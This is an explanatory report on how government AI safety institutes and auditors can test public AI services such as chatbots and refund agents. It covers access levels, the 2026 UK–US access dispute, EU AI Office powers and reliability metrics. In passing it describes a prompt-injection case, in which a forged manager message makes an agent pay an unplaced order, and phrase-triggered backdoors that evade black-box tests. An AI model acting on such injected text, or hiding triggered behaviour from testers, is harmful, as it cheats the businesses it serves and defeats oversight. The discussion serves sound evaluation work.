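# How government AI safety bodies can test publicly used AI services for reliability and accountability

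## What does it mean to test an AI service that the public uses?

An AI service is a complete product that a person uses, such as a chatbot on a shop's website, an assistant on a phone, or an agent (a program that carries out a task in several steps with little supervision). Each contains an AI model, the trained network that produces the outputs. Since November 2023, the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, Singapore and several other countries have set up public institutes to test AI. Most of their work has been on models, especially the newest and most capable ones, but the public uses services. Testing a service means measuring, according to a plan, how the whole product behaves when ordinary people use it and when some try to abuse it, and finding out who is accountable when something goes wrong.

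### Model and service

Hallucination, in which a language model produces a fluent but false statement, shows why the difference between a model and a service matters. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026), which calls services "systems", describes how this fault varies by setting. In a general-purpose model, it may be an invented historical fact. In a shop's customer-service chatbot, it may be a refund policy that the shop never had. If the chatbot also works as an agent, connected to the shop's payment software, the customer may receive the wrong refund, or a message that the money is on its way when no payment has gone out. A history student can look the fact up elsewhere, but the customer is unlikely to check the chatbot's answer against the shop's printed terms and has probably already made the purchase.

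A service combines a model with standing instructions, a store of documents from which the software fetches passages before the model answers, filters on inputs and outputs, a memory of earlier conversations, and tools for acting on other software. Any of these can introduce a fault or remove one. A sound model will give customers last year's refund terms if the document store still holds them instead of the current ones, while a filter may stop a false promise before anyone reads it. A good or bad score for the model therefore does not necessarily hold for the service. Developers usually compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and public leaderboards rank the scores. The Singapore AI Safety Institute considers these scores a possible starting point and little more, since a model that ranks high can still fail in a service with a company's own data, filters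 and long conversations.

What counts as a fault differs between a model and a service built on it. For a model alone, harmful content is roughly text that promotes violence or crime. Testers of a bank's assistant also need to know the bank's policies and financial sector rules, because a remark about pensions that would be harmless from a general chatbot may be unlawful advice from a bank.

### Reliability, security and accountability

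Reliability is how consistently a service does its intended task correctly in actual use. Security is how well it resists people who try to make it misbehave, leak data or act without authority. Accountability depends on the organisations around the service. It means that others can make an identifiable party explain what the service did, correct it and bear the consequences.

A service can do well on one of these and badly on another. Suppose testers send the refund agent 1,000 ordinary requests and it pays the right sum in 998 of them (the figures are invented). It is reliable on that task. Then one tester pastes in a paragraph written to look like a message from the shop's manager, and the agent refunds an order that nobody placed. The first thousand trials did not expose this weakness because nobody in them was trying to cheat. Conversely, an agent that refuses every request is very hard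 to defraud but useless to customers who are owed a refund.

Suppose that one of the two customers who got the wrong sum complains. The shop has kept no record of the agent's steps. It blames the firm that supplied the software, and the firm blames the developer of the model. The agent is as reliable as before, but nobody is accountable for it. More test requests would not have revealed this, so a tester has to look at the records, the contracts and the complaints procedure. A service with a much less reliable agent could be more accountable if the shop logged every step and a named member of staff repaid customers within the week.

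Records matter for reliability too. In *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by La Nación, Sayash Kapoor, an incoming assistant professor at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the example of an agent that books a flight. Older test methods checked only whether the agent had booked the right flight. An agent can pass that check despite making a serious mistake along the way, which only someone who reads the whole sequence of steps will find. According to the same story, there is no standard process yet for testing how safely agents act, even for a task this simple.

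### Evaluation, audit and assurance

People in the field often use these three words interchangeably. An evaluation is a planned measurement of what a model or service does. The 998 correct refunds out of 1,000 are an evaluation result, but that result alone doesn't show whether 998 is good enough.

In an audit, an independent examiner checks whether a service and its provider meet stated criteria, and reports a conclusion. The criteria might be that the agent must follow the shop's published terms in at least 99.5% of cases and that the shop must keep a log of every payment. On the invented figures, the shop would meet the first criterion and fail the second.

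Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify a stated degree of confidence in the service. To assure customers that they can rely on the agent next month, the shop would need the test result and probably the audit. It would also need reason to believe that the 1,000 test requests resembled real ones, that nobody has changed the agent since the test, and that someone will notice if it gets worse.

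The British AI Safety Institute was careful from the start not to overstate what its evaluations could show. Its methods included automated question sets, expert attacks on a model's safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a would-be wrongdoer, and tests of agents (AI Safety Institute, 2024). It said that these were not comprehensive assessments of safety, that it did not aim to designate any system as "safe", and that it did not guarantee the accuracy of the feedback it gave companies. It also kept the details of its methods confidential so that developers could not game them. That is a sensible precaution for an evaluator, but it is hard to reconcile with an audit, because the party being audited has to be able to see the criteria.

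### The institutes and their powers

Governments wanted evidence that did not depend on the companies. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) traces the institutes to the view that developers' evaluations of their own models were not enough for proper oversight. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who created the British institute, said companies cannot "mark their own homework" in a New York Times profile that The Indian Express republished.

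Sunak announced the UK AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to *Our First Year* by its leaders Ilott and Leung. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and has more than 100 technical staff. It describes its work as testing leading AI systems before and after their release and researching subjects that include cyber attacks, safeguards, the control of autonomous systems and influence on people's views. In its spending plans, DSIT (2025) gave the institute £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. A year later the government promised a further £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

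The American counterpart has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). TechRadar reported in *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) that an executive order of late September 2026 directed federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", which it defined, for the time being, as the same technologies. The body was then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) by mid-October.

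The centre's mandate is narrower than any of its names suggest. NIST's page on the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists tasks that include making voluntary agreements with developers, running unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security (especially cyber, biological and chemical ones), comparing American systems with those of adversaries, helping to write security guidelines, and resisting "burdensome" foreign regulation. None of the listed tasks concerns whether an ordinary consumer's chatbot gives correct answers.

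CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press story in La Nación. It has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its test reports. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics will alter or mute the findings, while others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both may be right, but an examiner that answers to politicians with a stake in the results has a weaker claim to be an independent auditor, whatever its budget.

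Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator, as the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. India and China have similar institutes but are not among its ten members.

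These bodies have less authority than the word "institute" can suggest. A regulator can compel a company to hand over documents, change a product or withdraw it. The AI Safety Institute wrote in 2024 that it was "not a regulator", called its work a secondary check, and left decisions about release to the companies. CAISSI also works by agreement. In other fields, one body often both tests products and regulates them. The US road safety agency crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards for manufacturers. The nearest equivalent for AI is the European Union's AI Office, which has a mandate to evaluate the most advanced models and also enforces the EU's AI Act against companies that supply general-purpose models.

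### Why the institutes began with new models

The founders of the UK's AI Safety Institute worried about being surprised by what new AI systems could do. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government argued that developers' ability to build powerful systems had outpaced their ability to make them safe, and that the first step was to understand what the systems could do, with regulation to follow. On that view, the newest model is the obvious one to test, because a government would want to know whether it can help someone carry out a cyber attack or make a weapon before thousands of companies build products on it.

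There were also practical reasons for this focus. In February 2024 the British institute had about two dozen researchers and could not evaluate every model on the market. It chose models by their estimated risk of harmful capabilities, based on the computing power used to train them and how widely available they would be. The leading companies had also agreed to cooperate on testing the next generation of models. A shop's chatbot built on last year's model would be unlikely to rank near the top by these criteria, even if it misled many customers.

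Some of the early work did consider the public. In one experiment, the AI Safety Institute had a language model act as a teenager's friend, as some existing apps do, and recommend a career. For a teenager who liked French and History and had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4% of the time. With less affluent parents, the figures were 13% and 74%. A user of a real service could suffer from this sort of fault without noticing it. But the researchers imitated an app instead of testing a company's app with its own instructions and filters, so the result doesn't show what advice real teenagers were getting.

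### The case for testing services

Three months later the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, criticised the whole approach in *Safety first?* (2024), which drew on conversations with dozens of specialists. The paper's central claim is that safety is not a property of a model on its own. When regulators test a drug, they have a fairly good idea of who will take it and how, and can weigh its benefits against its risks. A general-purpose model has no such settled use. Evaluating GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, would therefore reveal very little about the safety of an app built on it, and still less about how the app changed its users' behaviour.

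The institute also complained that developers can train a model on the test questions or choose tests on which it does well. It warned that small changes to a product can have unpredictable effects and may undo its safety features, so the version a government tests may differ from the one that reaches the public. It compared a testing body that cannot block a release to a drug laboratory working to standards the manufacturer had written. It wanted the British institute to test products in particular settings with each sector's regulators, and new laws to give that institute and the regulators the power to stop unsafe releases.

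The argument from context is the strongest of these reasons to test services, because the others apply equally well to models. A shop can tune its chatbot to a known set of test questions as easily as a developer can tune a model, and services change at least as often as models do. The argument from context is convincing for the faults that most users meet, such as the invented refund policy, but weaker for the dangers that the institutes were set up to study. Knowledge of how to make a pathogen resides largely in the model, so a government that waited to look for it in finished products could have looked earlier.

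Evaluation can be useful even without the power to block a release. Xander Davies of the British institute leads a team that attacks AI systems to test their safeguards. He told the New York Times, in the profile in The Indian Express, that companies try to fix the weaknesses his team finds and then report back. That is an insider's account, and the companies had their own reasons to fix those weaknesses, so it doesn't show that a company would fix a fault it would rather leave alone.

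The Singapore AI Safety Institute, a government body, took much the same position on context in July 2026. It argued that testers should examine services because that is where people meet both the benefits and the risks of AI. It also argued that tests should suit the product's purpose and users, and that testers should access the product as customers do, with its tools and filters in place. The directors of the network's institutes had discussed the same principle in San Diego in December 2025.

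The Singapore institute acknowledges that this kind of testing has drawbacks. Results that depend on one company's setting are hard to compare with results from another, and there is no universal pass mark. Testers also need expertise that running a benchmark does not require. For instance, judging a medical assistant's summaries takes clinicians, and testing a tool that screens job applicants takes familiarity with the law on fair treatment. The Singapore note is advice for evaluators, whether independent or inside a company, and does not address the demand for legal powers.

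The network as a whole has not moved from testing models to testing services either. Its first joint guidance, which the AI Security Institute describes in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), covers choosing benchmarks, making scores comparable, keeping proper logs and getting the best performance a model can give. The Singapore institute's case for testing services came out alongside it as a blog post.

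## What access does a government testing body need?

A government institute needs no special powers to test whether a shop's AI refund agent pays the right sum, because anyone with a browser can ask it for a refund. If the agent pays the wrong sum, the institute may also want to know why, and whether the shop had noticed. That information is in software and records that belong to the shop, the firm that supplied the agent and the developer of the model.

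### Four levels of access

The public interface is the app or website as a customer sees it. A programming interface (API) lets a tester's software send requests and collect the replies automatically. Privileged access means that the provider switches off filters for the tester, or hands over logs and the system instructions (the standing text that sets how the model should behave). Internal access extends to the model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its outputs), the training data and the provider's staff.

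| Access | Reliability | Security | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Supports a conclusion about the tasks that testers tried. Cannot explain a fault or, with hand-typed questions, find a rare one. | Can prove that an attack works. Cannot show that no attack would. | Shows whether users learn that they are talking to a machine, and whether complaints get an answer. Cannot show what the provider recorded or knew. |
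| API | Supports error rates from thousands of trials. Cannot describe the finished service if the API leads only to the model. | Supports automated attacks in bulk. Cannot show whether the model or a filter stopped an attack. | Gives testers a full record of their own requests. Cannot show what happened to real customers. |
| Privileged access | Can trace a fault to an instruction, a document or a filter. Cannot explain a fault that began in training. | Can measure the model and its filters separately. Cannot rule out behaviour that only a rare trigger sets off. | Logs can show what the service did and when. Cannot show who approved the design or ignored a warning. |
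| Internal access | Can link a fault to training data or a design decision. Cannot replace trials of the finished service. | Supports the strongest attacks and a search for dormant abilities. Cannot prove that no weakness remains. | Documents and interviews can show who decided what. Cannot make anyone put it right. |

The main benefit of an API is that testers can run many more trials. Suppose the refund agent makes a certain error in one conversation out of 10,000. A tester who types 100 conversations by hand has about a 1% chance of seeing it, while one who uses a program to send 30,000 requests has a 95% chance. But a developer's API may give access to the model without the shop's instructions, documents and filters, in which case testers would be testing a different system from the one customers use. If the shop's chatbot has no API, testers have to write a program that types into the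 chat window.

### The case for looking inside

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a rigorous audit requires more than querying a model from outside. They call such querying "black-box" access, because the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs. "Grey-box" access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings, such as the probability of each possible next word, and "white-box" access is unrestricted use of those workings. They also describe "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, source code, data and the results of the company's own tests.

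Their central objection is that there are too many possible inputs to try, so testers have to guess which ones matter. The 30,000 requests above would probably catch an error that occurs at random, but they would almost certainly miss a backdoor, a behaviour hidden in the model that only a particular phrase triggers.

Testers who have the model's weights can calculate how a small change to the input would alter the output, and use those calculations to search for an attack that works instead of guessing. They can also train the model a little further to see whether it has a harmful ability that it does not normally show. An automated auditor's detection rate also depends on its access.

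A tester outside the service also can't tell which part of it produced a result. If the refund agent rejects a forged message from the manager, either the model or a filter may have caught it, and a shop that later replaces the filter won't know whether it has lost that protection. The company could also game the test if it knows the questions. Companies have an interest in arguing that outside testing is enough. While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check a system than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues, who report this claim, call it unsubstantiated.

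*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs, at minimum, the ability to query the system from outside. An auditor can easily repeat queries, use the same method whatever the model's design, and test situations before customers encounter them. The results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice only for the version the auditor queried, and only if the company treats the auditor like any other customer, so the paper's claim of a general guarantee is too strong. Still, a reply from the service is direct evidence of what users get, which neither the weights nor the company's documents can provide. The paper accepts that some audits need more access but does not specify which ones.

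This reply is convincing for the faults that most users meet. A tester can spot an invented refund policy by comparing the chatbot's answer with the shop's printed terms, without needing the model's weights. Comparing outputs may also reveal a bias that no single user could notice, as it did in the British institute's career-advice experiment.

Deeper access is easier to justify for security testing, where one successful attack can matter more than a thousand correct replies. The useful evidence for accountability is mostly in the records of the company that runs the service. A testing body may therefore learn more from privileged access and a few documents than from the model's weights, which developers have the most reason to guard.

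### Access by agreement: the British dispute of 2026

The British institute cannot insist on any of this. It has no legal power to compel companies to share models, so it relies on their goodwill, and only legislation could change that (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

In practice, government testing bodies get access through voluntary agreements. Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed in May 2026 to submit models to both the British institute and its American counterpart before release, according to IT Pro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. The tests cover national security, large-scale risks to the public and the safeguards against them. Microsoft's agreement with the British institute also includes research into how conversational AI interacts with users in sensitive situations, which is closer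 to testing services.

For a time, it was enough for developers to grant access voluntarily. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and kept it from the public, the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for testing, according to the New York Times profile in The Indian Express. In August the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Reuters that he would consider regulation to require testing before release if necessary, according to IT Pro's *Reports: UK could consider regulation*.

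In September Anthropic did not give the institute the next version, Mythos 5.1. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee. Anthropic said that only a set of American organisations had the model. De Zoete also said that the institute still received some of the world's most capable models early and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

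On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from the UK institute until American authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). A British official confirmed Politico's story to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The two governments' accounts differed somewhat. A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, while British officials played down the effect and stressed how closely the countries were working.

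LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that the White House restored that access after lobbying by Narayan. The next day, Narayan said that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He also warned, in The Indian Express, that a country reliant on other people's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

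Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories. The institute may have gone without some models for longer, since Anthropic was already withholding Mythos 5.1 before the Politico story. It is also unclear how much access the institute regained. Ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access, and the only model Narayan named belongs to Google, a company the reported request did not concern.

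### Before and after release

Before a company releases a model, only that company can give testers access to it. A White House request to two companies was therefore enough to put the British institute's early testing of their models in doubt. Once a model is on sale, the institute can buy access as a customer. Opus 5.5, Sol and Luna had been out for two days when the Politico story appeared, so a British tester could have started testing them with an ordinary account.

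Testing as a customer would not have replaced the lost pre-release tests. Testing before release gives a company time to fix dangerous faults before the public encounters them, and the tester may be able to examine the model with its safeguards switched off. The loss matters less for faults such as wrong refund advice, because the tester needs the finished service to find them, and a British shop would not take its chatbot offline because of a letter from the US government.

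Governments can still interfere with services on sale. According to Business Standard, the American government blocked Anthropic earlier in 2026 from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. Such a ban shuts out British users as well as British testers, so the British public is at least not using an untested service. Testing is more awkward when the public can buy a service but its provider refuses to share logs or switch off filters. The institute could report what the service does, but it would still depend on the provider's goodwill to find out why.

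### What the European Commission may demand

The European Commission gained the power that the British institute lacks on 2 August 2026, when its AI Office began enforcing the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. According to the Commission's *Article 92* page, the office may evaluate a model to check that the provider is meeting its legal duties, if the information the office has requested is not enough. It may also investigate systemic risks, which are risks of harm on a very large scale, especially after an alert from its scientific panel. The office must consult the AI Board first, and it may begin by discussing the provider's own tests and safeguards. A request for access must state its purpose and a deadline, and a provider that refuses risks a fine.

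The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. The Commission may ask for the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and for the means to inspect and change the system's state during a conversation. It may demand every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It may also require the provider to switch off logging that would track the Commission's use of the model. This addresses the concern that a provider could see the test questions and fix only the model's answers to them. Independent experts may do the work on the Commission's behalf. Before appointing them, the Commission must consider any shared ownership between them and the provider, and any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months.

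This is far more than the British institute can require, but the power applies to models, not to the services built on them. A chatbot that invents refund terms is unlikely to pose a systemic risk, and the fault may be unrelated to the model developer's duties.

Under other parts of the Act, which deal with services, the AI Office also supervises AI systems built on a model from the same company or corporate group, as well as systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It can inspect those providers' premises and interview people. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*, it has all the powers of a market surveillance authority, the kind of body that checks products on sale. National authorities supervise the rest. It seems, then, that the AI Office would supervise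 ChatGPT, and a national authority would supervise a shop's refund agent built on the same OpenAI model.

Neither would yet find many rules to apply to an ordinary chatbot's mistakes. Chatbots have had to identify themselves as automated since August 2026, but the rules for high-risk systems do not start until December 2027, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Even an inspector with complete access to the refund agent could find no provision of the Act that sets how often it must be right.

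So far the Commission has mostly asked companies for information. It sent its first formal requests in late August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives the 29th. According to Mondaq, one set covered safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release, and went to developers of some of the most advanced models. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that in October the Commission was still reviewing replies about safety and security from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese.

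European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission does not seem to have announced even the milder step of an evaluation under Article 92. Until it does, nobody can say how quickly a company would hand over its weights, or what it would contest in court. So far, the British institute has published results from far more testing than the Commission has, even though it lacks the Commission's legal powers. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, through which it may learn things that testing a model would not reveal, such as that a company ignored a warning.

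### Terms of service and protection for testers

Independent researchers usually have no agreement with the company and no legal right to special access, so they test through ordinary accounts. A company's terms of service can forbid much of what a security test involves, such as trying to get around filters or sending automated requests in bulk. Researchers who do so anyway may lose their accounts or face legal claims. These terms restrict reliability tests less, because a researcher can test a shop's chatbot by asking about refunds, as a customer would.

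*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes "targeted safe harbors" to protect people who test in good faith. The protection would apply only to auditors who follow established best practice, and someone should still be liable for any harm. Both limits are sensible. If a tester tricks a live refund agent into paying out, for example, the shop should be able to get its money back. Developers could write this protection into their own terms without waiting for a law, though the companies that most need outside testers may be the least willing to do so.

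A government body can write permission to test into its agreement with a company. But if it suspects the company is giving it special treatment and wants to pose as an ordinary customer, it may face the same terms as a researcher. The EU rules partly address this by requiring providers to give access free of technical "or other constraints" that would materially impede an evaluation, which could plausibly cover contract terms. However, the rules apply only when the Commission formally requests access to a general-purpose model, so they do not help an academic, or a national authority that wants to test a shop's chatbot.

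### Public testers and private auditors

A testing body could not examine every service itself, even with full legal powers. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, examines nine auditing regimes in other fields, including aircraft certification, company accounts and cyber security at nuclear plants. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where the possible harm was severe and uncertain, the checks were costly and the information was sensitive. The paper therefore recommends that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical evaluations of advanced AI, especially those that need grey- or white-box access. Private firms under public oversight could run black-box tests and audits of governance and security.

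When a company chooses its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient, because it wants to be chosen again. A public body is more independent and can obtain security clearances, but it hires slowly. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the EU or the United States might need hundreds of people for this work. Their study describes how other industries divide auditing between public bodies and private firms, but it does not measure which division works best.

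Brundage and colleagues would give private auditors inside access to AI companies too, partly because they doubt governments alone will have enough expertise and staff or act quickly enough. They define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the highest, auditors can rule out serious deception by the company. The paper describes the lowest level as the best of current practice and the top two as not yet feasible. To keep private auditors honest, it calls for disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and a separate body to audit the auditors.

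Giving the deepest tests to public bodies makes most sense where the state can compel access, as the EU can. Britain is in a weaker position because its institute cannot guarantee that it will be able to run those tests. A private British auditor would face the same problem, because the White House can ask a company to withhold a model from a private firm as well as from a friendly government.

Stein and colleagues were writing about advanced models, but their division of work can also be applied to services. Private firms would run most tests of a shop's chatbot, because most need only outside access. There are so many chatbots that this is probably the only practical arrangement. The public body would still need its own testers to repeat a sample of the work. Outside access makes this easier, because anyone with an account can rerun a private auditor's questions and compare the answers.

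Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest a similar role for the British institute. The institute would help set requirements for private firms that test AI in critical infrastructure, and the UK Accreditation Service would certify the firms that met them. The institute already publishes Inspect, free software for running evaluations. Other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, and it could become a common standard. This role would require a political decision, because the institute's current remit is security research.

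## How is reliability measured?

A result such as 998 correct refunds out of 1,000 depends on choices the tester makes before testing begins: which requests to include, what counts as a correct refund, and how often to repeat each request. If those choices are poor, another tester who reruns the same requests will get the same misleading figure. Three official documents give advice on these choices, though none exactly fits the testing of a publicly used AI service.

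The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of national institutes, issued the newest guidance, *Best Practice*, in July 2026. *Best Practice* covers automated evaluations of models, in which software marks the answers to an existing test. It leaves out agents, attacks on safeguards, the design of new tests and the interpretation of results. Much of it builds on NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for the same kind of evaluation. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST released AI 800-2 as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The network's guidance still linked to the draft in July, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version since.

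Singapore's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, from the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, is the only one of the three about services. The Singapore AI Safety Institute published an adapted version of its procedure in July 2026. The method is far from settled. Earlier that year, the network's members agreed that services should be tested but left open how to do it, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. In August NIST released another draft, AI 200-2, which ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes as a four-stage method for organisations that want to build their own evaluations. Comments closed on 6 October.

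### The claim and the failures that matter

A reliability claim has to state the task, the period and the conditions before a tester can check it, so "the refund agent is reliable" is too vague. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes an international standard that includes all three. A testable claim would be that when a customer writes in English about an order from the past year, the agent pays the sum due under the shop's published terms in at least 99.5% of cases, as long as the shop changes neither the agent nor the terms. Readers can also see from such a specific claim what the test leaves out, such as customers who write in Polish.

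The network uses the word "construct" for the ability or quality that a tester wants to measure, and advises testers to define it before they choose a test. A test has construct validity if it measures that quality and not something merely related to it. A multiple-choice test on the shop's refund terms would show whether the agent can pick the right rule out of four, but not whether it can find the customer's order, apply the rule and pay the money. A score of 100% could therefore be accurate and still be weak evidence that the agent can handle refunds. The network warns that automation adds to this problem, because testers tend to end up measuring whatever software can easily mark.

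The next step is to list the ways the service could fail, with how likely and how harmful each one would be. The Singapore AI Safety Institute suggests asking what the service can do, which safeguards it has, which risks they don't cover, and what would happen if they failed. A refund agent might pay the wrong sum, pay the wrong person, reveal another customer's address, or report a payment it never made. The agent also has to cope if the payment software goes offline or sends back a garbled reply.

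Some of these failures are worse than others, so a single overall error rate is rarely enough. When a tool screens job applicants, an employer who worries about missing good candidates will care most about recall, the share of suitable applicants that the tool selects. An employer with too many interviews will care about precision, the share of selected applicants who are suitable. Similarly, a shop can count wrongly denied refunds separately from wrongly paid ones. The shop has more reason to look for the wrong payments, which is a good reason for an outside tester to count both.

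### Realistic conditions and representative questions

A test has external validity if its results hold outside the test. The Singapore institute therefore advises testers to reproduce the conditions of real use, including the service's memory of earlier conversations. But the test must not touch live systems, because the shop would then make real payments to simulated customers. The tester therefore needs a copy of the payment software that behaves like the original, since a copy that always answers instantly and correctly would make the agent look better than it is.

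The questions have to match the service's purpose. For a tool that writes medical notes, the institute recommends asking it to summarize conversations between clinicians and patients instead of answering multiple-choice questions about medicine. It also advises testers to map all the topics, kinds of failure and levels of difficulty before writing any questions, then decide how many cases each needs. The questions should be worded like those of real users, some of whom are vague or hostile. For example, if every request in a test of a shop's service is polite and includes an order number, the test doesn't represent many of the shop's customers.

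The mix of questions can change the score as much as the quality of the service does. Suppose the agent handles 98% of simple returns correctly but only 70% of disputes over damaged goods (the figures are invented). If one request in ten is a dispute, it gets 95.2% of all requests right. If a tester fills half the set with disputes, the score falls to 84%. Testers have good reason to include many difficult cases, because they learn most from them, but they should then weight the results to match what customers ask. The shop's own logs are the best guide to that, but a tester with outside access doesn't have them.

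Few testers can write thousands of good questions by hand. The Singapore institute suggests starting with a small, carefully made set, expanding it with variations, and having experts check these and compare them with logs from real users. The questions should stay secret because developers and shops can tune a product to a test they have seen. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that in July 2026 NIST began a programme that tests models on data hidden from developers.

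Testers will also get too high a score if they adjust their prompts until a model does well and then report its score on the same questions. The network's guidance counts this among the most common and consequential mistakes in drawing out a model's abilities. It recommends setting aside two to five items for a first look, then using 70–80% of the rest for adjustments and keeping 20–30% unseen for the final result. A tester of a finished service can keep more for the final result, because the shop has already written the instructions and the tester should not change them. The tester still needs some questions to refine the marking scheme.

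### Reference answers and graders

Every question needs a standard for marking the answer. This may be an exact sum for a refund, or a set of criteria for a complaint, such as that the reply must tell the customer how to appeal and must not contain anyone else's personal details. Fixed rules in software can check the sum cheaply and give the same result each time. Human graders are the most reliable for replies that call for judgement, but they are slow. An AI judge can mark such replies in bulk, but both the network and the Singapore institute advise testing its verdicts before relying on them.

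The reference answers can be wrong too. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents deal with simulated customers and can issue refunds and change bookings. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, including wrong reference answers and ambiguous instructions, so the team kept only the other 26. The agents' success rates rose significantly on the cleaned set. The scores for how well an agent's stated confidence matched its results also rose, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Since even an established benchmark had this many faults, a testing body that writes its own tasks should have a second person work through the answers.

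### Repeated runs

A service may answer the same question correctly one day and wrongly the next, so a tester who asks each question only once cannot see this variation. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Rabanser and colleagues set it to zero wherever the developer allowed this, but the agents' results still varied. They attribute the remaining variation to causes such as rounding differences in the calculations and the load on the provider's servers.

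Two services can each score 90% in different ways. Service A has a 90% chance of answering any given question correctly. Service B answers the same 90% of questions correctly every time and always fails the other 10%. The table shows the results a tester would expect from five attempts at each question.

| Measure | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 90% | 90% |
| Questions on which all five attempts succeed | 59% | 90% |
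| Questions on which at least one attempt succeeds | over 99.9% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency, from 0 to 1 | 0.64 | 1 |

The 59% is 0.9 to the fifth power. Researchers use pass^k for the share of questions answered correctly on all k attempts, and pass@k for the share answered correctly at least once. The two are easy to confuse, and here they rank the services in opposite orders. Pass@k suits a programmer who can try five answers and keep the one that works. Pass^k is the better measure for a shop whose agent handles refunds, because each customer wants the first attempt to be right and the shop has thousands of customers.

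Outcome consistency, a measure from Rabanser and colleagues, shows how steadily a service performs, regardless of how often it succeeds. For each task they take the success rate p, calculate (2p − 1)², and average the results. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Service A's true score is 0.64, but five attempts per question would give about 0.71 on average, because a short series of runs tends to understate how much a service varies.

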